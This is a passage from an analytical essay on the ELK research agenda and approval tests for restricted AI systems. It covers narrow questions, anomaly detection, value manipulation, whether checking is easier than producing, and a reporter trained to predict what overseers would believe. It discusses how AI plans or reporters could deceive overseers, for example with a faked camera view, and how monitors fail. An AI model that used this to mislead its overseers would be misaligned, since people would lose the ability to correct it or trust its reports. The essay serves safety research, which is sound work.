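Uncertainty about these answers would also make the system abstain more often, because each added delegate, like each extra question, raises the chance of an error. If the AI is 99% confident of each delegate's choice, and the errors are independent, it can be only about 82% confident of twenty in a row, which a strict test would count as unclear.

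Most of those errors may not matter. Nearly any delegate would object to being starved or left powerless, so the AI could mistake one delegate for another and still rank a plan that impoverishes everyone below one that doesn't. It might not know which of two safe and prosperous futures the last delegate would prefer, but it wouldn't need to in order to keep up with a rival.

Overseers could also avoid hypothetical answers by asking directly about control. They could ask, "Will the money be in an account that only Ana can use?" This is a narrow question about an event the AI has to forecast anyway. A "yes" would show that the money was still Ana's, though somebody might have manipulated her into wanting to give it away.

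## What do ordinary questions miss, and what does covering the gap cost?

Narrow questions can miss manipulation that changes what a person wants. They can also stop having a clear answer if the world changes too much. To guard against either problem, an overseer has to reject more actions or move more slowly, and both further reduce competitiveness.

### The chair and the strawberry

In one borderline case from ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and its overseer asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. Nothing in the AI's description stays the same for a minute, but the AI should say yes, because the overseer uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair still looks as it did. If somebody had swapped the chair for an identical one, the claim that this chair had been there all along would be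 plainly false.

Suppose somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether such a thing is still the same object, and the AI can't settle this by knowing more about the chair. The question "Is it the same chair?" therefore no longer has a clear answer. It would still be false to say that nothing had happened, because the answer to "Has anyone replaced any part of it?" is clearly yes.

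In another case, an AI makes a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. ARC doesn't expect a correct answer to whether it is really a strawberry, since nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as one. The overseer can instead keep asking why the thing on the plate is the way it is. An ordinary strawberry's history leads back through seeds and earlier plants to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The manufactured one has no such history, so the best available answer may be that something happened which the overseer can't understand.

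Asking about a strawberry's history restores a clear answer, but an overseer who insists on a history she understands will reject every manufactured strawberry, including cheap and harmless ones. If she instead asks whether anyone who eats them will fall ill within a year, she can approve the harmless ones, though she will miss an illness that takes longer to appear. A rival that manufactures food would have a large advantage over her if she insists on the history, and a much smaller one if she asks about illness.

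### Hidden facts and unsettled questions

Ramana Kumar, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, distinguished two problems that can be confused in these cases. One is that the facts may be hidden, as when a photograph covers the vault's camera lens. The other is that a person who knows all the facts may still have to work out what the answer ought to be, as with the chair replaced piece by piece.

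Ajeya Cotra replied that ARC was setting such unsettled questions aside, but it still expected to handle cases where people could understand the outcome without understanding how it had happened. Mark Xu thought the two problems might overlap. ARC wanted correct answers about the diamond however alien the world became, but it wasn't trying to answer questions that people would need to deliberate on further. Christiano accepted Kumar's distinction and objected only to sorting whole states of the world into ones people understand and ones they don't. He imagined a normal room and a crazy one, where questions about the normal room stay easy, but said the strange and the familiar would in reality be much more mixed.

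In Christiano's view, a restricted system needs to abstain only when something strange affects what the overseers are asking about. If strangeness anywhere made every question unclear, the system would have to abstain in any world with unfamiliar technology.

Kumar doubted that a question could be unambiguous if no possible observation could settle it. He pointed out that observing also involves acting. For example, someone whose view is being filtered by tiny machines might disable them first. Christiano answered with a toy universe in which we know exactly which features make people believe there is a diamond. We could then say whether those features were present, even if people inside that universe had no way to find out.

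Charlie Steiner objected to assuming, until something goes wrong, that people are competent at every judgement of interest. He was happy to identify some judgements that people make competently and to elicit knowledge relevant to those. But whether a diamond is "the same" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, so a search for plans that get a "yes" may find cases where that thinking fails. He later allowed that stumbling into such cases by chance might be tolerable, but he expected that optimization could push an AI's plans towards the limits of human judgement.

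Suppose one plan in 10,000 satisfies the wording of a question while defeating its purpose. A person who thinks of 20 plans has about a 0.2% chance of including one. A search through a million candidates will find about 100 of them, and if cheating is easier than succeeding, some may rank near the top.

Christiano asked for a concrete case in which people might judge either way and the wrong judgement would be catastrophic. Steiner thought such cases exist. Kumar was more conciliatory. A person's beliefs can depend on how she came to hold them, and he understood ARC to be postponing that problem because ARC's methods also fail in cases where the problem hardly arises.

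Steiner's objection is a good reason to limit the list to questions people have shown they can judge. A shorter list makes each approval more trustworthy, but it also means overseers can evaluate fewer actions.

### Strange but harmless changes

ARC's view is that if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. Some operations on the aorta are a hard case for this view. Surgeons cool the patient to around 20°C and stop her circulation for perhaps half an hour. She has no pulse, and her brain may show no electrical activity. An overseer from 1900 who asked whether she would be alive throughout might well have been told "unclear", even though the operation was going to plan. The overseer could avoid this problem by asking about a later time, such as whether the patient will be at home and well in two months.

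Brain implants are harder to deal with. ARC's examples of disasters that a normal-looking scene might conceal include tiny computers partly controlling people's neurons. Doctors already treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes that send pulses into the brain to reduce tremor. A question broad enough to detect the computers will also flag this treatment. Overseers could separate the two by asking whether the patient requested the implant and can switch it off. But somebody has to notice that the treatment was wrongly refused, propose the new questions and check whether they can be abused, and a rival can sell implants while this happens.

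ARC's claim is therefore more convincing as a warning sign for whole populations than as a rule for individual treatments. Stopping is sensible if it becomes unclear whether most of a city is alive, but the same uncertainty about one patient on an operating table may only mean that medicine has improved.

Adding more plain questions may not solve the problem. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that people revise their concepts when they meet a sufficiently new situation, and that how they do so depends on what they value. Someone who cares about a patient's memories may extend "alive" to an exact copy of her brain, while someone who cares about her body may not. An AI trained only on value-neutral answers would have no record of those preferences. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where such an AI would have learned about our values if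 it extended the concept correctly anyway, since its designers deliberately left those values out of the data.

Another participant in that debate suggested that the AI needn't extend the concept. Asked about a diamond that had been taken apart molecule by molecule and reassembled, it could answer "ambiguous". The approval test would treat that answer as unclear and refuse the plan. This seems the safer choice, but it would mostly block plans that use the newest technology. If the most valuable plans also tend to use it, the loss could be far larger than the share of refused plans suggests.

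### Looking for the normal reason

ARC later tried to replace questions about what a thing is with a test of why it looks as it does. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up from 2022, starts from examples in which the diamond appears on camera because it really stayed in the vault. On a new case, the method asks whether the diamond appears for the same reason. Let $f(x)$ be how strongly the model predicts, in situation $x$, that the diamond will look safe, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted examples. For a new situation $x^*$, the aim is to find how much of

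$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that already make $f$ vary among those examples, and how much comes from something new.

A robber might replace the diamond with a replica that matches it atom for atom. Whether it is the same diamond then becomes a puzzle, as with the chair, but the test of reasons still gives an answer. A diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because its atoms hold together against small disturbances. In the robbery, a huge disturbance removed those atoms, and the picture stayed the same only because somebody engineered a match.

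The method flags unusual processing inside the model, so an unfamiliar situation would not necessarily be flagged. If the method worked, this would help reduce false refusals. For example, the case of a patient on a new drug could pass if the model predicted her recovery in the ordinary way. But if a treatment kept people healthy for an entirely new reason, the method would need some additional way to distinguish it from a fraud.

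Some reasons may also be hard to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from arithmetic. One test for whether a number $n$ is prime picks a random whole number $a$ smaller than $n$ and passes $n$ if $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Primes always pass, and nearly every number that passes is prime. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of $a$. Somebody who knows only that a number passed can't tell whether it passed because it is prime. If honest plans and tampering were similarly indistinguishable, a cautious system would have to refuse both.

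Researchers have begun to test the idea on language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) trains models to behave normally in some cases and anomalously in others, then tests whether detectors can flag the anomalous ones. Overseers could respond to an alarm by filtering out the episode or by examining it more closely. When something new but harmless sets off the alarm, a closer look is better for competitiveness because it takes time but may allow the action to go ahead. Experiments with planted behaviour can show whether a detector notices a difference, but they are a weaker guide to how often it would stop a new medicine.

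### Influence that looks like chance

Narrow questions can also have clear answers and still miss what matters. In an example from ARC, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain tipped a neuron that way. A person who doesn't understand the machines would have called the choice random, and ARC accepts "randomness" as an answer. If Alice instead asks for the capital of France, she can explain Bob's answer of Paris by saying that he learned it. An AI that confirmed this explanation when a machine had supplied the word would give an unambiguously false answer.

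Narrow elicitation can therefore expose interference with a process people understand, but it can't distinguish chance from a clever plan that works through things they don't understand. Xu raises a similar difficulty in the comments. If someone replaced a person with a copy who made subtly different moral judgements, no experiment whose result people could confidently predict would reveal the swap.

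In ARC's main example, which is more mundane, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second advertisement. Ana watches it, and nothing seems to happen. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. At no point could she have noticed anything wrong by examining her own thinking. An AI that judges its plans by what she eventually concludes, as in the delegation scheme, would count the result as a success and have no reason to warn her.

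ARC doubts that its methods could ever make an AI report this sort of manipulation. It proposes to exploit the fact that such manipulation happens only when somebody selects an action very carefully, and so is rare by default.

### Comparing possible worlds

Before Ana watches any advertisements, she has no strong preference among the many she might see. The AI can therefore consider what she would come to think in each of the worlds that look equally good to her now. In almost all of them, she thinks a world full of paperclips would be bad, so the AI should distrust the one in which she loves it. The AI can do this even if neither of them knows how the advertisement works or that it was manipulative.

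A simple version would take an average. Let $W$ be the set of worlds that look equally good to Ana today, and $u_w(o)$ how much the Ana in world $w$ would eventually like outcome $o$. The AI scores each outcome by

$$\bar U(o)=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}u_w(o).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements, and only one makes Ana love paperclips. On a scale from 0 to 10, the version of Ana who saw that one rates the paperclip future at 10 and an ordinary future at 2, while the other 999 versions rate them at 1 and 7. Averaged over all 1,000 versions, the paperclip future scores about 1.01 and the ordinary one about 7.00, so the AI has no reason to help bring about the paperclip future. These numbers are only an illustration. ARC says that a formal version would involve many complications, and calls the approach its best current guess.

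The set of worlds must include what others might have done. Christiano explains this in the comments with two AIs that both want to manipulate the same person. If one fails, the other succeeds, so varying only one AI's choices makes no difference to what the person ends up wanting. Suppose each AI has 1,000 advertisements, only one of which works. Varying both AIs' choices gives a million combinations, and the person stays unpersuaded in 998,001 of them. This comparison reveals the manipulation, but only if the AI can reason about choices that an adversary considered and didn't make. ARC isn't sure that anyone can ask an AI about such choices, even after solving narrow elicitation.

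Ana's own AI might also find it easier to manipulate her future self into contentment than to earn money for her. ARC proposes having a person in one possible future judge what happens in another, so that a manipulated Ana would have no say in how her own future is scored. The people in the two futures might want different things, which complicates this, but ARC thinks the basic idea can probably work.

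### The altered atmosphere

An unusual result can be a good one. ARC supposes that people can think properly only in roughly the air they evolved to breathe, and that slightly different mixtures would drive them mad so slowly that an observer wouldn't notice. An AI compares 100 mixtures that all look acceptable to Ana. In 97 she gradually goes mad, and in three, including ordinary air, she stays sane. The averaging rule therefore favours the conclusions she reaches when mad over those she reaches when sane.

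ARC therefore treats the average only as a presumption, which a good argument can overturn, such as the argument that a situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. The AI doesn't need to know why strange air harms people, but it does need to recognise which changes could matter and be careful when it can't tell. It might shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to change things slowly.

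ARC does not extend the same exception to whatever would have happened anyway, because an adversary may already have arranged that. The exception therefore protects ordinary air but not the marketer's advertisement. It also favors the familiar, although much of what people want from advanced AI is unfamiliar.

### Good arguments go too

In the Alignment Research Center thread, Wei Dai asked why the method wouldn't also filter out good arguments for changing your values, such as ones you hear from a friend. Christiano replied that it would. If all worked well, it would remove anything in the environment that significantly changed a person's values, unless she specifically wanted it.

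Thomas Clarkson is a real case of the kind Wei Dai had in mind. In 1785 he entered a Cambridge essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, but his research turned him into one of Britain's leading campaigners against the slave trade. On most other questions, he would probably have written a good essay and gone into the Church. Anyone comparing the possible competitions in advance would have found one odd world in which he gave up his career for a cause, and the averaging rule gives no way to distinguish that world from the one with the paperclip advertisement.

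The exception for what people specifically want can narrow the comparison. If Clarkson had set out to discover whether slavery was wrong, the competitions would not have looked equally good to him, and the comparison would have covered only those that helped him find out. In Christiano's own example, people specifically want to work out what to eat, so they don't want the AI to treat a meal as just another arrangement of atoms they might have swallowed. But Christiano doesn't expect the method to work out whether a person's friend is being helpful or manipulative if she can't say herself.

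He said people could cope by reflecting separately until they were wise enough to decide whom it was safe to hear. They could also deal only with people they trusted, or commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers, though he warned that the time for such commitments was fast approaching and would pass. Wei Dai said he had thought the proposal was more ambitious, and suggested that ARC make clear that the proposal doesn't let helpful arguments through.

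### What the protection gives up

Most advice would pass the filter. If an AI tells Ana that a bridge is closed, she changes her route but not her values. The filter starts to block useful advice when the information would change what she wants, such as a doctor's account of old age that would persuade her to retire early. The filter should let such advice through if she asks for it, but she can't ask for an argument she doesn't know she needs.

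The loss for a business depends on whose values the system protects. A company whose system protects only its overseers' values can still advertise to everyone else. If the system must also avoid changing customers' values in ways they didn't ask for, the company gives up part of advertising and most of political campaigning, while an unrestricted rival keeps both. But the rival's owners may win the market and then spend the proceeds on a cause that somebody else chose for them, and they couldn't detect this from their revenue figures.

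Caution about rapid change could reduce competitiveness only modestly if it just causes delay. If two parties with equal resources both grow at 20% a year, but one adopts everything a year late, the late party always has what its rival had a year earlier. Its share of their combined resources stays at about 45%, or at a third if both grow at 100% a year. Refusing whole kinds of change is worse, because it lowers the growth rate itself and the share keeps falling. A restricted system would therefore lose much less ground by studying a new brain implant for a year than by banning implants, provided that a year is enough to find the right questions.

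## Can most valuable actions be judged by their consequences in this way?

How far a restricted system falls behind depends partly on how many valuable actions can't be judged by asking about their consequences, however long overseers search for the right questions. AI safety researchers have long argued about the closely related question of whether people can check work they couldn't have produced. Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth are pessimistic, and Christiano is optimistic.

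### Correct, useful and safe

"Checking" an AI's output can mean asking whether it is correct, useful, or safe. An output is correct if it meets its specification, useful if it serves its intended purpose, and safe if using it leaves people unharmed and in control.

An automated system can meet its specification and still kill people. A commenter on *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about handing safety research over to AI, gives the example of aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. In 1992 an Air Inter flight hit a mountain near Strasbourg, probably because the crew had set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

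A correct answer can also be less useful than it looks. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful to mathematicians but isn't new mathematics.

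The approval test concerns only safety. To compete, a restricted system must also be correct and useful, but so must an unrestricted one, and both use the same predictor and the same search. If the AI can't tell a good business plan from a bad one, neither version will make much money. Evidence that people can't check an AI's work therefore counts against the restricted system only when they can't check whether the work is safe.

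### A plan nobody could have thought of

Yudkowsky makes the pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster that he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He starts from the premise that somebody with a powerful AI must use it for a *pivotal act*, a single action drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it only as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be.

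Nobody can carry out such an act today, so an AI that could would have to know something about the world that people don't. People therefore couldn't use their own knowledge to work out all the effects of the AI's plan. If they could, Yudkowsky argues, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that domain. He concludes that no AI output is both decisive and checkable by humans before they use it.

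In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano rejects the premise about pivotal acts because he thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. He also expects AI to become very useful for such work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", since checking a result is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research and development.

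Yudkowsky's conclusion is about people who inspect a plan using their own knowledge, but under the approval test they would rely on the AI's knowledge. In his example, people in the thirteenth century see the design of an air conditioner and don't understand why cold air comes out. But they could ask whether the room will be cool tonight and whether everybody sleeping in it will wake up, and they would understand the answers. Yudkowsky would doubt that the answers were honest, which is a separate problem.

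Refrigeration provides an example of a harm those two questions would miss. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases such as methyl chloride, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Around 1930 chemists found a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons, that was far safer to have in a kitchen. If a householder had asked an AI whether her family would be unhurt, it could truthfully have said yes. In 1974 two chemists warned that the new gases would destroy the ozone layer. To catch that in advance, the householder would have had to ask about skin cancer around the world several decades later, and the AI would have had to know the answer.

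Christiano accepts that some bad actions have no consequences people can recognise for many years, and he thinks the report on eliciting latent knowledge describes this difficulty well. By the time the consequences appear, the world may be too complex for people to evaluate them.

The disagreement over pivotal acts also affects whether overseers would approve a restricted system's actions, even when they can check the consequences. Burning all the GPUs would fail the approval test because overseers would clearly see that it destroys other people's property and cripples the hospitals and banks that depend on it. Christiano adds that an AI lab with enough power to do this could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. A restricted system probably can't perform the kind of drastic act Yudkowsky thinks is necessary, but if Christiano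 is right, it can contribute through many modest actions, which are much easier to ask about.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people think that checking a solution must be easier than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Similarly, a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but checking whether the site works takes very little time.

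Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition comes from a biased sample. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard to solve. But NP includes only problems where checking is easy, so this doesn't show that checking is easier than solving in general. Wentworth's counterexample is a computer program that eventually halts. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt.

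One commenter replied that nobody has to accept every program. If a contractor delivers a program and you can't tell whether it halts, you can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture will halt only if there is one. With an added instruction to stop after a million steps, the program obviously halts, but it will miss any counterexample that takes longer to find.

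A restricted system can do the same by looking for plans that are plainly safe. The philosophical question then becomes a practical one about how much better the best plan overall is than the best plainly safe one.

Wentworth's side replied that an adversary can write a program that only looks obvious. The two sides then discussed everyday cases, including peer review. Reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one, but perhaps only because reviewers don't have to find every mistake. If missing a mistake carried a death sentence, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. The optimist answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under those rules either.

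Secure software is a harder case for the optimist, because a reviewer has to look everywhere for holes and an attacker needs only one. But a reviewer who is shown a hole can usually confirm that it is there, so one AI could look for holes in another AI's code. The optimist had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. A third commenter objected that an AI that only points out problems never tells you that there are none left.

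That objection is the most relevant one to the approval test, because answering yes to "Will everyone be unhurt?" means claiming that there is no harm anywhere. Narrow elicitation partly avoids this difficulty. A break-in is an ordinary event in the world, so overseers can ask the predictor whether one will happen in the next year instead of searching the code for holes. But the predictor may be unable to tell whether a clever attacker will find a hole, in which case it should answer "unclear".

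Another comment raised the problem of deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world. This may be harder still, because it depends on how the rest of the strategy could go, and asking about outcomes doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Buying a data centre hurts nobody, for example, but overseers would need to ask who will control it in five years as well as whether the builders will be safe.

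In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to whether checking is generally easy. He doubts that it is. If it were, delegating work would generally be viable, whether to a contractor or to an AI. His halting example shows that there's no general rule, but a system that can choose among many plans needs only enough good ones that are plainly safe.

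### Research that nobody can grade

Alignment research is a hard case because a mistake in it could make every later system unsafe. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes evaluating the AI's output from evaluating the process that produced it. People can use other AI systems to help evaluate an output, but he doesn't know how far such help can go. He finds it hard to imagine it enabling average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to evaluate new research in string theory.

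When people can't judge an AI's output, they can study how it behaves on tasks they can judge and try to work out whether it will behave the same way on the rest. Carlsmith thinks this could be extremely powerful, even without much insight into the AI's internal workings, as long as the AI isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that developers can ultimately measure capability by something objective, such as revenue, and try again if they get it wrong, whereas they can only measure alignment by human judgement, which may be mistaken. This weakens the earlier point that poor judgement about what is correct and useful affects the restricted system and its rival equally. It does, but the market will correct that judgement for both, and will do much less to correct judgements about safety. Over time, the AI's plans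 could improve faster than anyone's ability to tell whether they are safe.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that a programme of automated safety research could end in catastrophe even if none of the AI researchers is scheming. In the version of the programme that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes, the AI systems of one generation help people to study the next, and the final product is a single estimate,

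$$P(\text{the next agent is not scheming}\mid\text{the evidence}).$$

Overseers could ask narrow questions, such as "Will the next agent copy itself to a computer outside the company?" But there may be no existing AI that can answer them correctly.

### Five kinds of action

How much this matters depends on the action. The table lists five kinds of action, from the easiest to judge with narrow questions to the hardest. The order is a judgement rather than a measurement.

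| Action | Is it correct? | Is it useful? | Will people be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a formally checked proof | A computer can check every step | Experts may take years to decide | Almost always clear |
| Making a software fix that has tests | Tests catch many failures | Users soon notice | Usually clear, unless attackers are involved |
| Giving patients a new drug | Chemists can confirm what it is | Trials can show | Clear questions, uncertain answers before trials |
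| Following a corporate strategy | There is rarely a specification | Profits show, often late | Clear for some harms, disputed for others |
| Changing how an AI trains | Tests show the intended change | Performance shows | Depends on everything the new system does |

A formally checked proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer verify each step. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Publishing a theorem rarely hurts anyone. One exception would be a fast method for factoring large numbers, which could let thieves read messages protected by the widely used RSA encryption, and overseers could ask about that risk.

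This sort of certainty is possible for only a limited range of actions. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, doubts that explicit, verifiable software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. A developer who allowed only verified programs would have a very safe system but be much less competitive.

Most software fixes are easy to judge, because the harm would be obvious, such as lost data, and the owner can usually restore the old version. But the exceptions can be serious. At the end of 2011, a volunteer's small addition went into OpenSSL, software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Another developer had reviewed the addition, and it did what it was meant to do. It also contained the flaw later called Heartbleed. For two years after the release, anyone who knew about the flaw could read passwords from the memory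 of affected servers. If an overseer had asked an AI whether the addition worked, the answer would have been yes. Asking whether a stranger could read the server's memory would have exposed the problem, but only if the AI had noticed the flaw.

"Will the patients be alive in five years?" is a good narrow question to ask about a new drug, but perhaps nobody can be 99% sure of the answer for a molecule that no human has ever taken. The usual solution is to divide the action into smaller ones. A first trial in twenty volunteers, at a low dose and with doctors present, can pass the test when treating a million patients can't, and its results make the next answer more certain. The main drawback is the time this takes, but a rival selling medicine in the same country has to run trials too.

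The overseer's choice of questions also matters. In the late 1950s doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. An overseer who asked only about the drug's effects on the women would have missed most of the harm.

For a corporate strategy, overseers can ask whether the company will have more money and who will control it. The answers depend on how competitors, customers and regulators respond, so few will meet a strict threshold years ahead. People also agree less about what to refuse. If a supermarket cuts its prices and a competitor goes bankrupt, several hundred people lose their jobs and many thousands get cheaper food. Overseers can get clear answers about both effects and still not know whether to approve the plan. They would have to decide beforehand which harms count, perhaps by allowing anything that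 is legal and physically hurts no one. They could then judge much of a strategy, because it consists of smaller decisions such as where to build a warehouse.

Changing an AI's own training is the hardest of the five. The consequences include everything the new system does, and the old system may have to predict the choices of a smarter one. Anthropic has studied a more manageable version, in which AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and each fault has a score. On deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. Narrow questions such as "Will the score improve?" work well for changes like these, but better scores on ten known faults are little evidence about faults nobody has thought of.

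Changes to how an AI is trained may be among the most valuable actions an AI company can take, since a better-trained AI is better at everything else. Overseers might avoid having to predict how the new system will behave by requiring its actions to pass the approval test too. They would then ask whether the new system will be able to act before anyone has approved the action. This is a much easier question, but each new system would need its own reporter, and a developer that waited for one would lose time to its rivals.

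### What AI systems did in 2026

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt looked at large software engineering projects that need few new ideas and have results that are easy and cheap to check. He expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time on reasonably difficult projects of this kind that would take a person years or even decades. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that in July the research organisations Epoch and METR released MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks. AI systems completed some tasks that take people a week, but not the hardest ones.

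*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the usual explanation for the gap between this and the same models' poor results in original research. Developers train the models by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check, which works best when good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. A commenter under *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thinks this is only part of the reason, and that the same projects are also easy to split into pieces for many workers who know little about the whole.

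The software results are encouraging for a restricted system, but the evidence is indirect. They show that a great deal of valuable work is easy to check for correctness, but, as Heartbleed illustrates, a program can pass its tests and still be unsafe to use.

Original research went much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. A second model, tried on one of the questions, failed in much the same way.

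The authors were confident in their verdicts, rating their certainty 4 and 5 out of 5, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer accepted none of the drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as discerning. This weakens the apparent support for Christiano, which is that both the people and the machines were better at recognising bad research than the agents were at producing good research. One of the outside AI reviewers was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its opinion too much weight, which suggests a risk in letting a system choose among its checkers.

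The checking also required a lot of expert effort. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Everything they graded, such as originality and significance, concerned whether the research was correct or useful. They didn't need to judge whether a dull paper about language-model personas would hurt anyone. An unrestricted system would have written the same paper, so the study provides little evidence of how much the approval test would reduce competitiveness.

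The gap between producing work and checking it was largest in mathematics. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without experts. In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, all with complete proofs in Lean, according to Quartz (2026). On October 6, it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, from an evaluation in which its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

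The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total. The figure covers only one day's corrections, so it doesn't estimate how many errors remain. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said about half of the results were released without full verification.

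An overseer who insisted on a formal proof would have held back more than half of the main results, many of which are probably right, though the delay might not be long. Mint reports OpenAI's statement that its model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it. Judging whether a result is new and important is slower, because mathematicians still have to do it and there are 372 groups of results to read. Overseers can judge safety without much of this delay, because a wrong proof about fluids may waste a month of a mathematician's time but is unlikely to injure anyone.

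### The price of an expert's time

Some actions can be checked but are not worth checking. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Christian Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automation. The cost of verification depends on how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and on what the few people able to judge it charge for their time.

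Suppose it costs $10 to have an AI draft a contract, and a correct draft is worth $1,000. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour can check it in two hours, the client gains $390. If checking takes four hours, the client loses $210. Catalini and colleagues expect that in such cases companies will mostly use the work unchecked and let hidden risks build up, because the pressure to automate is so strong.

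Narrow elicitation would change this calculation. The lawyer wouldn't have to read the contract, because the client could ask the reporter whether the contract will ever oblige her to pay more than a certain amount. The main expense would be establishing that the reporter's answers are reliable, and a developer could spread that over every action the system takes. However, narrow elicitation wouldn't shorten the wait for feedback, because nobody can confirm a five-year forecast in less than five years. Trust in answers about the distant future would therefore need some other basis.

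Nobody appears to have measured what share of valuable actions overseers can judge by asking narrow questions. It ought to be easier to find out how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores, but Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Even a precise share could mislead, because narrow questions might work for a company's thousand software fixes but not for the one change to its AI's training that determines whether it keeps up.

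## What if the AI's answers cannot be trusted?

The approval test works only if the reporter is truthful, and nobody knows how to train one that reliably tells the truth. The obvious method may instead produce a reporter that predicts what people would believe. Overseers who can't tell which kind they have will either approve plans that fool them or refuse many plans that would have been fine.

### Two reporters with the same training record

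Developers can grade only the answers they can check. Christiano and colleagues therefore begin with easy cases. A weak AI operates the SmartVault, and its attempts at tampering are so clumsy that a person watching always knows what happened. Developers reward the reporter for matching that person's answers. Then they use the reporter on a stronger AI's plans and hope it stays honest.

This training could produce a *translating reporter*, which puts what the predictor has inferred about the room into ordinary words. It could also produce a *human-predicting reporter*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the forecast footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. As long as the person is always right, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ when a plan fools the person. If the thief's photograph is good enough, the translating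 reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the human-predicting reporter answers that it is on the pedestal.

Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people regularly fail to notice one kind of theft, training penalizes the translating reporter for reporting it, but not the human-predicting reporter, which repeats the mistake.

Better data helps only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, and an observer who checks three other flaws sees nothing wrong. A reporter that predicts this observer will score badly. But a reporter that predicts a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, can score as well as the translating reporter. That reporter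 will still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

### How the approval test comes to reward tricks

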